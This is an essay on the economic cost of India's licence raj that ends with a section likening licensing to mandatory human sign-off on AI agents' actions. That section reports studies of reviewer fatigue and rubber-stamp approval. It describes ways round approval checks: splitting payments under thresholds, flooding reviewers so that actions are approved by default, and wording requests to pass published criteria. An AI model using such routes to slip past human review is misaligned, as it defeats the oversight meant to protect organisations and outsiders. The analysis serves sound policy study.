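A tariff cut may not increase imports while licenses limit them. Suppose a component costs 100 rupees abroad and carries an 80 percent tariff, and licenses are so scarce that it sells for 200 rupees in India. If the government halves the tariff, the license holder pays 140 rupees instead of 180 but still sells at 200, because no more components enter the country. The license holder gains the 40 rupees the government loses. If the government then ends licensing, the price falls to 140. A researcher who recorded only the tariff would attribute the whole 60-rupee drop to the tariff cut, although the cut alone would not have lowered the price.

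Manur (2022), in *From Protectionism to Global Integration*, describes India's tariffs before 1991 as mainly a source of revenue, while licensing determined what people could import. In the 1980s the government raised tariffs as it relaxed some licenses, and tariff revenue grew from 20 to 44 percent of the value of imports.

The tariff studies could therefore have picked up some of the effects of removing licensing, if licensing also fell most in the industries with the largest tariff cuts. They could also have missed much of the effect, because the government freed most inputs from licensing at about the same time, and the year effects in the equations remove any benefit that all industries shared.

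Topalova and Khandelwal came closest to separating the effects of tariffs and import licensing by comparing groups of industries. Tariffs fell by roughly similar amounts on consumer goods and on machinery and materials, but import licensing remained much stricter for consumer goods. A 10-percentage-point cut in the tariff on a firm's own products raised productivity by 0.9 percent among firms making machinery and materials. It had practically no effect among firms making consumer goods, as one would expect if licenses were still keeping foreign competitors out.

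However, the two groups differ in other ways, and the estimate for consumer goods is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.7 percent to a gain of about 0.8 percent, so the gap between the groups is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

Consumer goods makers gained about 5 percent for each 10-point cut in input tariffs. Their products were still protected, but they could now import most of their materials and machines without a license. For makers of machinery and materials, the effect of input tariffs was unclear, and its direction changed with the statistical method.

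Goldberg and colleagues also found that tariff cuts increased the number of imported varieties more than twice as much for inputs as for final goods, and they suggested the remaining controls on final goods as one possible explanation. Together, these comparisons suggest that lower tariffs had much larger effects where licensing had ended, but they do not show how much firms would have gained if the government had ended licensing without cutting tariffs.

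### The cost of being refused an input

Estimates of license premiums, such as Krueger's, miss any good that officials kept out completely, because something that nobody imports earns no premium.

Manur retells Ahluwalia's story of a manufacturer who wanted to import thin stainless steel for electric irons. Officials refused because Indian firms made steel sheet, although it was so thick that the irons would have been almost too heavy to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that each iron needs 10 rupees of imported steel, costs another 120 rupees to make and sells for 150. If the firm cannot make a usable iron without the imported steel, the refusal costs it 20 rupees of profit per iron, twice the value of the steel. Estimates based on license premiums omit this loss, as well as the loss to any customers who would have paid more than 150.

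A missing part could also make other equipment useless. In Panagariya and Rajagopalan's *India's Trade Policy (1940-1965)*, the economist Arvind Panagariya describes imported photographic equipment that stood idle because its owner could not replace the bulbs. Even successful applicants could wait five to seven months for ordinary imports and a year and a half for machinery, and they could later lose their licenses. Sunil Mittal, who later founded a large telecom company, built a business importing Japanese generators in the early 1980s. The government canceled his license in 1984 after two Indian firms received permission to make generators. The risk of such cancellations gave manufacturers reason to avoid designing products around parts that officials could cut off.

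The surge in new inputs after 1991 suggests that such losses were widespread. Between 1989 and 1997 the number of product types India imported rose from 2,958 to 4,115. Licensing may not have kept out all of the additional 1,157, because high tariffs had made some inputs too expensive and firms may have had no use for others until the economy grew. None of the three main studies separates the effect of licensing from these other causes, so none gives a total for the cost of refusals.

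## How much licensing cost the whole economy

To estimate what licensing cost India as a whole, some economists have examined whether the economy grew faster after the government eased the controls. Others have modeled how the economy would have performed without them. Studies that compare industries cannot show this total.

### When growth rose

The main increase in India's growth came about ten years before the government abolished most licensing in 1991. If licensing held the economy back, growth should have increased afterward. Rodrik and Subramanian (2005), in *From "Hindu Growth" to Productivity Surge*, put growth in income per person at 1.7 percent a year from 1950 to 1980 and 3.8 percent from 1980 to 2000. ("Hindu growth" was economists' name for the slow growth of the first three decades.) Their productivity figures rise in the 1980s and then slip a little.

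| Period | Output per worker (annual growth) | Total factor productivity (annual growth) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 1970–80 | 0.7% | −0.5% |
| 1980–90 | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 1990–99 | 3.3% | 1.6% |

They also used a statistical procedure to find the year in which average growth changed most clearly. It gave 1979 for all four measures they tried.

Rodrik and Subramanian argued that policy reform could not explain a change so early. Rajiv Gandhi's delicensing began only in 1985, and 60 to 80 percent of industry still needed licenses in 1991. Protection against imports rose in the 1980s. They thought public investment could explain more. If it takes five years to affect growth, government spending from the late 1970s could account for 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points of annual growth.

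Rodrik and Subramanian's own explanation is a change in the government's attitude toward business. Indira Gandhi returned to power in 1980, dropped much of her socialist rhetoric and sought the support of big business. They call this shift "pro-business", meaning that it raised the profits of existing firms, as opposed to "pro-market", which would have helped new firms and consumers. As evidence, they show that states whose governments were allied with the ruling party in Delhi grew no faster than others in the 1960s and 1970s but grew faster in the 1980s, especially in registered manufacturing. A friendlier attitude could explain this pattern, but it can't be observed directly, and extra public money or quicker permits for the ruling party's allies could have had the same effect.

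The economist Arvind Panagariya disputes both the dates and the explanation. In *India in the 1980s and 1990s* (2004), he excluded the crisis year of 1991–92, because the reforms could not yet have had any effect, and compared several periods before and after it.

| Period | Average annual growth of national output |
|---|---|
| 1974–75 to 1978–79 | 4.9% |
| 1978–79 to 1987–88 | 4.1% |
| 1981–82 to 1987–88 | 4.8% |
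| 1988–89 to 1990–91 | 7.6% |
| 1981–82 to 1990–91 | 5.7% |
| 1992–93 to 2002–03 | 5.9% |

Excluding the three boom years from 1988 to 1991, growth in the 1980s was no better than in the late 1970s. Growth also varied significantly more from year to year before the reforms than after them. Panagariya credits the boom partly to reforms that Rodrik and Subramanian consider minor. The number of types of machinery that firms could import without a license rose from 79 in 1976 to 1,329 in 1990, and the higher threshold in the Monopolies Act freed 90 of the 180 large business houses to expand in their established lines. Panagariya attributes the rest of the boom to unsustainable borrowing. Foreign debt tripled during the 1980s, from about $21 billion to $64 billion, and the crisis of 1991 followed.

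The choice of years helps Panagariya's case. The 4.1 percent average includes 1979–80, when output fell by 5.2 percent. Leaving out that year and the rebound after it raises the average to 4.9 percent. The boom followed two bad harvests, and during it farming and related activities, which made up over a third of the economy, grew 7.3 percent a year. But the slump of 1979–80 also helps Rodrik and Subramanian, because it lowers the average for the 1970s and gives the 1980s a low starting point. Panagariya notes that another researcher, Jessica Wallack, dated the break to 1980 using gross domestic product and to 1987 using gross national product, although the two series are almost identical. *The 1991 Reforms, Indian Economic Growth, and Social Progress* argues instead that growth accelerated gradually from the mid-1970s and that the acceleration is hard to link to particular policies.

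The two sides differ less about licensing than their labels suggest. Rodrik and Subramanian give letting existing firms expand their capacity as an example of pro-business policy, and Panagariya counts the same change as reform. Both accounts fit the evidence that existing factories were the first to respond to delicensing after 1985. The two sides disagree about how much such a small relaxation could achieve and whether growth would have lasted without the reforms of 1991.

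That second disagreement makes growth rates a poor guide to the cost of licensing. If India would otherwise have kept growing at 5.7 percent a year, growing at 5.9 percent made the economy only about 2 percent larger after eleven years. If growth would otherwise have fallen back to the 4.8 percent of 1981–88, the gain was about 12 percent. Both figures include the effects of every other reform made at the time.

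### Labor and capital in the wrong factories

Models avoid the problem of dates by estimating how much more India could have produced with the resources it had. Misallocation is the output lost when labor and capital are in less productive firms than they could be. Suppose one factory earns 200 rupees from every 100 rupees' worth of labor and capital, and a competitor earns 100. Moving 10 rupees' worth of labor and capital from the second to the first adds about 10 rupees of output. As the better factory grows, it must lower its price to sell more, so the gap narrows. If resources can move freely, they should keep moving until both factories earn the same from each rupee of inputs.

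Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, measured these gaps using records of about 40,000 registered Indian factories a year from 1987 to 1994. (The final version appeared in 2009.) In the simplest form of their model:

productivity lost to misallocation (in logarithms) = (σ ÷ 2) × variance of log revenue per unit of inputs

Here σ measures how readily buyers switch between competing factories' products, and Hsieh and Klenow set it at 3. A variance of 0.4 would then lower the logarithm of output by 0.6, so removing all the gaps would raise output by about 82 percent.

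In 1994, Indian factories at the 90th percentile earned five times as much per unit of inputs as those at the 10th. The American ratio was 3.3. Some gaps exist even in a lightly regulated economy, and some are errors in the data, so Hsieh and Klenow used the United States as their benchmark. They estimated that Indian factories would have produced about 40 percent more in 1987 and 1991, and 59 percent more in 1994, if resources had been allocated as well as in the United States. Manufacturing was only about 16 percent of the economy, so the gain comes to at most 6 to 10 percent of national output, before counting any extra investment that higher productivity would attract.

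Licensing seems to explain little of this loss. Misallocation got worse between 1991 and 1994, just after the government had abolished most licensing. Industries delicensed in 1991 had smaller gaps between factories than other industries, but this was already true before the reform, and delicensing did not narrow the gaps further. Among these industries, the gaps widened where small-scale reservation still limited firm size. Hsieh and Klenow suggest that reservation may have kept delicensing from working.

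Another of their tests, however, suggests that licensing held back improving factories, even if other barriers kept the total gap wide. A factory that becomes more efficient but cannot get permission to expand will earn unusually high revenue per unit of inputs. Before delicensing, in the industries delicensed in 1991, the factories whose efficiency was rising fastest earned about 3.3 times as much per unit of inputs as those whose efficiency was falling fastest. Afterward, the ratio was about 1.8.

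The model also omits the most direct effects of licensing. It takes the number of factories as given, so its estimate excludes the output of firms that never started because they could not get a license. It also compares factories only within an industry. If officials licensed too many confectionery plants and too few cement works, the model would show no loss as long as each industry divided its own resources well.

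In *Static Allocational and Efficiency Impact on Growth*, Bhagwati, Srinivasan and Panchamuki (1975) estimated how many rupees of Indian labor and capital each industry used to earn or save one dollar of foreign currency. In 1968–69, when the official exchange rate was 7.50 rupees to the dollar, cement used about 11 rupees and biscuits and confectionery about 56. They thought that moving resources between industries might yield gains of 30 to 50 percent in sizable parts of industry. They warned that costs would rise as the lower-cost industries expanded, and that the estimates depended on unreliable data about license premiums. Costs also differ between industries in unregulated economies, but Bhagwati and colleagues blamed the controls, mainly because officials had largely ignored costs when they gave out licenses.

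All these figures depend on the assumed value of σ and the accuracy of the data. Raising σ from 3 to 5 increases the gain from removing every gap in India in 1994 from 128 to 230 percent. Factories that misreport their revenue or capital also look better or worse than they are. In *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2017) developed a correction for such errors that eliminated an apparent sharp decline in how well American manufacturing allocated its resources. Hsieh and Klenow's checks could not settle whether Indian data contain more errors than American data.

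Even accurately measured gaps can have causes other than licensing, such as labor law. According to *Contract Labor and Establishment Growth in India*, contract workers rose from 21 percent of non-managerial staff in plants with more than 100 workers in 2000 to 40 percent in 2015. Large firms had long since stopped needing industrial licenses, but they evidently wanted workers on terms that permanent employment did not offer.

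### Growth inside large plants

If licensing had kept resources in less productive factories, productivity should have risen after 1991 as more productive ones gained market share. Bollard, Klenow and Sharma (2013), in *India's Mysterious Manufacturing Miracle*, looked for this effect in data on registered plants from 1980 to 2007. Productivity growth sped up from the early 1990s, by a large but imprecisely estimated amount. But the increase came from plants with at least 200 workers becoming more productive, rather than from resources moving between them.

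They then checked whether productivity had grown faster in industries with more reform. They found no reliable link between faster growth and delicensing, tariff cuts, foreign investment or the end of small-scale reservation. Even on generous assumptions, these reforms together explained less than a third of the growth in manufacturing productivity between 1980 and 2007.

The method behind this result is in dispute. *Are We Undercounting Reallocation's Contribution to Growth?*, a 2013 working paper from the United States Census Bureau, argues that the usual ways of breaking down productivity growth can understate the part that comes from moving resources between plants. Reform may also raise productivity within plants. A factory that is allowed to import the right machine or drop an obsolete product becomes more productive without taking workers from a competitor. Even so, productivity should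 have grown faster in the industries with the most reform, unless the main benefits reached all industries equally.

The evidence from Bollard and colleagues therefore counts against large gains from delicensing alone, at least in manufacturing. Gupta and colleagues describe how services contributed most to India's growth, while manufacturing never took off as it had in other fast-growing countries. The manufacturing industries that did well mostly relied on capital or skilled workers, although India had abundant unskilled labor.

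### The price of machinery

Import licensing could have slowed the whole economy by making machines expensive. The price of investment goods relative to other goods in India rose 44 percent against an international benchmark from 1981 to 1991, then fell 26 percent by 2006. Johri and Rahman (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of India's Relative Investment Price*, built a model to see how much of the rise and fall import policy could explain.

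The model's main assumption is that before 1991 the government allowed in a fixed quantity of foreign machinery each year. As the economy grew, more firms wanted machines, so the price in India rose even though neither the limit nor the tariff had changed. Firms combine imported machines with Indian goods to build new plant, and the cost of the plant follows this rule:

price of new plant ∝ (Indian price of imported machines)^s

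where s is the share of spending on new plant that goes to imported machines. If s were one-third, for example, a doubling of the price of imported machines would make new plant 26 percent more expensive. Firms would then invest less, leaving workers with less equipment.

In the model, the price of investment goods rises 23 percent before 1991, about half the actual rise, and falls 31 percent afterward. The model implies that by 1991 the tightening limits had made output per worker 3 percent lower than in 1981, after allowing for general growth in productivity. Removing the limits and cutting tariffs by 71 percentage points then permanently raised output per worker by 20 percent.

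The 3 percent is the closest figure here to an isolated cost of licensing, but it covers only the damage that the limits added during the 1980s. The 20 percent includes the effect of a very large tariff cut, so it cannot be attributed to the end of licensing alone. The fixed limit is also a strong assumption for a decade in which, as Panagariya showed, the government freed over a thousand types of machinery from licensing. In support of that assumption, Johri and Rahman reported in an earlier draft (2017) that imports of capital goods fell by 28 percent relative to national output between 1981 and 1991. Many of the newly freed machines may have been ones that few firms needed.

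### A weighted group of other countries

Researchers can also estimate the effect of the reforms with the "synthetic control" method, which compares India with a weighted group of countries whose combined income closely followed India's before 1991. If a mix of 60 percent one country and 40 percent another matched India's income before the reforms, the same mix after 1991 serves as a forecast of India's income without reform.

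Irwin cites a study by Amaya (2020) that used this method and put the gain from the reforms at 25 percent of national income by 2000. By Panagariya's yearly figures, India's economy grew about 66 percent between 1990–91 and 1999–2000. If the gain was 25 percent, the economy would have grown only 33 percent without the reforms, or just over 3 percent a year, a return to its old slow pace.

That is possible, since the government had nearly run out of foreign currency and could no longer sustain growth by borrowing. But the estimate depends on whether the other countries had the same prospects as India in 1991. If some had debt crises or wars in the 1990s that India would have avoided, the method exaggerates the gain. The estimate also covers all the reforms together, including the devaluation, the tariff cuts and the opening to foreign investment, so industrial licensing could account for most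 of the 25 percent or very little of it.

### Why the totals differ

The estimates are not rival answers to the same question.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger | 1964 | Value of import licenses and some other permits | 7.3% of national income |
| Mohammad and Whalley | 1980–81 | Value of rents from trade, capital, goods and labor controls | 30–45% of national product |
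| Hsieh and Klenow | 1987–94 | Misallocation between registered factories in the same industry, from any cause | 40–60% of manufacturing output |
| Johri and Rahman | 1981–91 | Tightening limits on imported machinery | 3% of output per worker |
| Johri and Rahman | After 1991 | End of those limits, plus tariff cuts | 20% of output per worker |
| Amaya | 1991–2000 | All the reforms of the 1990s | 25% of national income |

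The estimates differ most in whether they measure rents or lost output. Krueger assumed that competition for permits used up the whole value of the rents. In Johri and Rahman's model, the rents are extra profit on imported machines that goes back to households, so the only loss comes from lower investment. A license to import a lathe could therefore add its resale value to Krueger's total, and add to Johri and Rahman's the output lost because other factories had to do without a lathe.

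Adding the estimates together would count some losses twice. If a mill built an extra shed to qualify for more imported yarn, Krueger's method would count its cost as part of the rent used up, and Hsieh and Klenow's would count the same shed as capital that earned too little. Both methods omit other losses, such as sales lost because a firm never opened.

None of the estimates isolates the cost of industrial licensing. The estimates that cover the most controls give the largest totals, while studies that tried to isolate the effect of delicensing found it small or hard to detect. This is consistent with firms needing several permits, so that removing one requirement had less effect on its own. For example, a firm freed from industrial licensing in 1985 could still be refused a licence to import parts.

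### South Korea's permits

South Korea also rationed credit and imports, yet its economy grew much faster than India's, which is hard to explain if permits are harmful in themselves. In the 1960s and 1970s, Park Chung Hee's government controlled the banks and decided which firms received cheap loans. It restricted many imports but gave exporters access to foreign materials. Rodrik and Subramanian describe South Korea's reforms in those decades as pro-business, like India's in the early 1980s.

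The economist Alice Amsden argued in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that the difference lay in what the government demanded in return. Korean firms got loans and protection on condition that they met targets, above all for exports. Exports were a useful test because foreign buyers had no reason to favor a Korean firm that made poor or expensive goods. An Indian firm with a license could sell to customers who had few alternatives, so its sales revealed much less about its efficiency.

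India tried similar conditions in the artificial silk scheme, but the commerce ministry did not enforce most of the export bonds. In *Locked in Place* (2003), Vivek Chibber argued that this kind of enforcement was weak because Indian industrialists, who could profit from a protected home market, resisted discipline. Korean industrialists accepted it, he wrote, because they needed their government's support to export, which they wanted to do with help from Japanese firms that already had customers in America.

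The comparison is weaker because Park's government also devalued the currency and let exporters buy many inputs at close to world prices. Economists who favor free trade therefore argue that South Korea grew because its exporters escaped the controls. India's exporters faced an overvalued currency, and according to Irwin, merchandise exports were only 3 to 4 percent of national output from the 1950s through the 1980s. Tying every license to exports would have excluded most Indian firms unless the exchange rate changed too.

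South Korea had other advantages, including land reform, widespread schooling and a lot of American aid for its size. Its government also made expensive mistakes, such as a push into heavy industry that had created excess capacity by the late 1970s. Nobody knows whether the country would have grown faster with fewer controls. Because it is famous for its success, it may also be a poor guide to what usually happens when officials hand out credit and import rights.

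The Korean method would have been politically hard for India to copy. Park came to power in a coup and could threaten business owners as an elected Indian government could not. In *A Sixth of Humanity* (2025), a history of India's development, Devesh Kapur and Arvind Subramanian emphasize that India tried to build a state, an economy and a nation at the same time, with universal suffrage from the start. Indian ministers who cut off a failing firm risked losing its workers' votes and its owners' donations.

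The comparison shows that rationing can coexist with fast growth, which is evidence against blaming the permits alone for India's slow growth. It is weaker evidence that India could have kept its licenses and simply attached better conditions, since that would have required a different exchange rate and a government able to enforce the conditions.

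## Mandatory human approval of AI actions: what the Indian record suggests

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending email. Many agents ask a person for permission before some steps. A sign-off is a human approval required before an action may proceed. For example, a bank might let an agent prepare payments but require a manager to confirm each one.

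An Indian industrial license was a compulsory approval, so the history of licensing may help predict how rules requiring human sign-off on AI actions would work. In 2024, people in India's technology industry compared AI permits to the license raj, but they meant government permission to release an AI model. Extending the comparison to an agent's individual actions is an inference, as are the other parallels below, unless attributed to a source.

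### India's permission rule of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory took effect immediately, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* noted that the advisory lacked uniform definitions of terms such as "untested", "significant" and "Indian Internet".

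Three days later a minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that only large platforms, not startups, needed permission (Lokmat Times, *Advisory on need for permission for AI deployment not applicable to startups*, 2024). His remarks did not match the official notice, so companies were unsure whom the rule covered.

Critics soon brought up the License Raj. Pratik Desai, whose company had built a language model for farming, warned of a "License Raj 2.0" that would benefit only a select few, according to KNN India's *Start-ups Red-flag Prior Govt Approval For AI Deployment; Dub Move Anti-Innovation*. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) reported similar warnings from technologists and industry experts.

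On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory without the permission requirement, presumably because of the industry's concerns, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024). *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) took the quick withdrawal as a sign of the government's agility. The episode is evidence of what people feared from AI permits, but the requirement lasted only two weeks, so nobody could observe how officials would have used it or what companies would have spent to influence them.

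### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in hiring, education and migration. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action.

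The EU AI Act's one real sign-off rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database. An organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are obvious users of these systems, so this exception could greatly reduce the rule's effect.

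An explanatory passage of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. A company can therefore supply its own approvers without applying to an official.

None of this applies yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law published on 24 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

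### The argument from licensing

The argument that sign-off could repeat the problems of licensing has four premises:

1. A compulsory approval that is scarce has a price.
2. Whoever grants the approval can sell, delay or withhold it.
3. Applicants with staff and connections gain the most.
4. A high volume of requests turns review into a formality.

The Indian evidence is strongest on price. In the 1960s, holders of an ordinary import license could sell it illegally for roughly its face value. Nobody could resell permission for an AI agent to delete a particular file, so its price would be whatever the applicant would pay for a quicker answer. Suppose a firm loses $200 a day while its agent waits, and the law accepts approvals only from a few accredited reviewers, all of them busy. A reviewer could charge up to $200 extra to answer today instead of tomorrow. Developers who approve their own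 agents' commands would not face this charge.

Indian officials had power over applicants because nobody else could grant the license. Some applicants paid "speed money" to get their applications processed. Private approvers could exploit the same position, as Indian manufacturers did when they charged for letters saying they could not supply a machine. A government permit for AI models would give officials similar power. Most sign-off inside a company would not give approvers that power, because the company can replace one who demands favors.

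The evidence that connections helped is mixed. India's 28 biggest applicants had almost the same approval rate as everyone else, but a Delhi office cost them far less per application than it would have cost a one-time applicant. Review staff could give large AI users a similar advantage. If a review team costs $500,000 a year, a company with a million requests a year pays 50 cents for each, while one with 5,000 pays $100. A small firm could avoid this cost by having its owner approve requests, unless the law required specialists. Desai's warning about a select few is a similar prediction, though it concerned government permits for models.

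The Indian record is weak evidence that a high volume of applications makes reviewers less careful. Letters of intent more than doubled between 1970 and 1971, and the industry ministry's secretary told the Estimates Committee of the Parliament of India that officials did not examine applications meticulously at that stage. He added, "We are now more inclined to agree to give a licence than not to." But he attributed this to a new attitude toward applicants, not to the number of applications, and the letter's designers had always intended a light examination. The rush of applications also left a large backlog.

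Whether overloaded reviewers delay requests or approve them carelessly probably depends on which mistake harms them more. An Indian official who approved a bad project risked an inquiry but lost little by waiting. A developer whose agent stops mid-task loses time at once, and most requests turn out to be harmless. Reviewers of AI actions inside a firm are therefore more likely to approve carelessly than to delay as Indian officials did.

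### Three causes of scarcity

A government can make approvals scarce by capping them. India had a limited amount of foreign currency to distribute, so hiring more licensing officers would not have produced more imports. Krueger's theory of dissipation, in which people use up a permit's value competing for it, best fits this kind of scarcity. Neither Article 14 nor India's 2024 advisory capped the number of approvals, so estimates of India's import rents should not be used to predict what sign-off would cost.

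Approvals also become scarce when officials have discretion but no stated criteria, because applicants cannot tell what will succeed. India's nylon applications were delayed because the government had not settled its policy, so extra clerks would not have helped. The undefined terms in the 2024 advisory could have put AI companies in the same position, giving them reason to lobby for a favorable reading even if the ministry had been willing to approve every model.

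Approvals can also run short simply because reviewers have limited time. Suppose one reviewer can handle 100 requests a day on average, and requests arrive at random. If the time needed for each request also varies randomly in the way that simple queueing models assume, the average time from arrival to decision, in days, is:

time = 1 ÷ (100 − requests per day)

| Requests per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided requests |
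|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 day | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 day | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 day | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |

A 10 percent increase in requests, from 90 to 99 a day, makes the average wait ten times as long. At 99 a day, the reviewer has time for only one more, so the backlog from a busy morning takes a long time to clear. At 100 or more, the backlog keeps growing. If every request took the same time to review, the average wait at 99 a day would be about half a day.

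The reviewer can shorten the queue by checking each request less thoroughly. A reviewer who handles 100 requests in an eight-hour day has 4.8 minutes for each. Cutting this to 2.4 minutes doubles the reviewer's capacity. If 99 requests arrive each day, the average time to a decision then falls from a full working day to less than five minutes.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, reached a similar conclusion with a more general model of people reviewing AI output. When a queue is long, each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so it is rational for reviewers to examine only riskier items and to spend less time on those. But the errors they miss can create repair work, which lengthens the queue again.

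### How closely people check agents' requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests. This figure alone does not show carelessness, since most requests are probably safe. Indian officials approved a similar share of applications under the Monopolies Act, after waits that often exceeded six months. To learn whether approvers are checking requests, researchers need to know which ones the approvers should have refused.

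Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. A classifier, a second AI model that judges each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake would not damage their own projects, so people may be more careful at work. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing permission requests with its classifier. Low stakes do not easily explain why refusals fell as sessions went on, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

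Reviewers on real projects also became more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28 to 42 percent, and the average number of comments on the code fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

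The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. Growing backlogs could explain this, which would mean that reviewers became slower and less thorough at the same time.

Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people check more. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 percent among those who did not. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests without close review. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval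 than others for six of seven types of action. The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

Some users turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and lists user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often automatic approval causes damage.

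People push back more when an agent asks about something they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of its requests for individual actions. Many of those users probably wanted a different approach and had not spotted a danger, but they had evidently read the plan. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, who said that how closely they checked depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues concluded that software should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

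### Where the comparison with licensing breaks down

Human approval of AI actions is meant to prevent harm, whereas most Indian licenses rationed production and imports. When officials refused a manufacturer steel for electric irons, India lost the irons and gained little. A reviewer who stops an AI agent from deleting a customer database can prevent far more harm than the delay from review causes. India's losses from licensing therefore cannot show that mandatory approval does more harm than good, because they don't account for the harm that approval prevents.

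India still requires industrial licenses for dangerous goods such as explosives. In 2025 a panel at NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, proposed ending most other prior approvals but keeping those needed for national security, significant public interest, or preventing serious harm to public safety, health or the environment, according to Business Today's *Scrap licences, end NOCs, curb inspector raj* (2025). Outlook Business' *Govt eyes 15-year licence validity to cut business red tape* reported that the government had wanted to scrap licenses in areas including drugs, explosives and the environment, but found this unworkable and considered longer-lasting licenses instead. The Indian experience is an argument against using permits to ration output, but a much weaker one against requiring approval for hazardous activities.

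An approver's incentives also depend on who employs them. Indian officials did not bear the loss when a factory opened late, but a company does when its own manager holds up its AI agent. The company therefore has a strong reason to avoid delays like the worst in India, and it can add reviewers or drop pointless checks to do so. It has less reason to prevent harm to outsiders. If an agent sends customers' medical records to the wrong address, the customers bear much of the damage, so the company's approver may say yes too quickly. An independent approver would have less reason to favor the company, but would also have less reason to answer quickly and might be able to charge for doing so.

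Removing an approval also moves power to someone else. When India ended licensing, the decision to build a plant passed from officials to firms, which then had to compete for customers. If an organization stops requiring human approval of an AI's actions, whoever directs the AI gains that power. Suppose a company director wants to destroy records that investigators may ask for. A clerk could refuse or report the request, but an AI agent with access to the files might need nobody else's help. Requiring a second person's approval would restore the chance of a refusal, although the same power to refuse let some Indian officials collect bribes.

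This point about power is an argument from incentives, and none of the studies of agent approval tested it. Automated checks do not remove the problem, because somebody has to write their rules. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets elsewhere, and lets customers add other prohibitions. Such a system could stop a careless employee but would be a weak check on whoever controls its settings.

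### Designing a sign-off rule

Exempting small cases from approval saves reviewers' time. India exempted plants below a set investment from licensing, which spared many small firms an application. But size limits can also distort decisions. Small Indian producers of reserved products apparently held back investment to stay under the size limit. Similarly, an AI payment agent could split a $10,000 transfer into 20 payments of $500 to stay under a $1,000 approval threshold, unless the rule added them together.

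Size is also a poor measure of danger when a short command can run a long script that nobody has read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends sorting requests by risk instead. Automated rules would handle low-risk, reversible actions, and people would review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect. Safety would suffer when the rules wrongly classed an action as harmless, because no person would see it. Exempting small companies, as Chandrasekhar did in 2024, has a similar weakness because a small company's model can still do serious harm.

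Time limits did little in India because officials faced no consequence for missing them. The three-month rule did not provide for automatic approval if the government took longer. A 2026 Delhi bill would go further by treating an application as approved if the authority missed its deadline, according to Outlook Business' *Delhi Ease of Doing Business Bill 2026*. The city has also begun issuing "deemed licenses" to food businesses. ThePrint's *MCD records 28 pc rise in food business licences* (2026) reported that the city issued 895 of them in about a month, compared with around 700 ordinary licenses in the same period of 2025, and planned surprise inspections of the holders. The rise suggests that the process became easier, but it does not show whether the food is safe.

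Default approval would be much riskier for AI agents. In the earlier example, where reviewers receive 99 requests a day and can handle 100, about 37 percent of requests take longer than a day. Approving requests automatically after a day would shorten the queue, so somewhat fewer would reach the limit, but those that did would go ahead without review. Anyone who wanted to get a harmful action through could first flood the reviewers with harmless requests. A time limit with default refusal avoids this danger but stops useful work whenever reviewers fall behind.

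Published criteria reduce the need for influence if they settle cases. India's test of whether an import was essential settled very little, and the Alexander Committee's proposed list of restricted materials and components was clearer. A similar list of restricted actions for AI agents, with everything else allowed, would miss dangers its drafters had not foreseen, and a dishonest user could learn from it how to word a request so that it passed.

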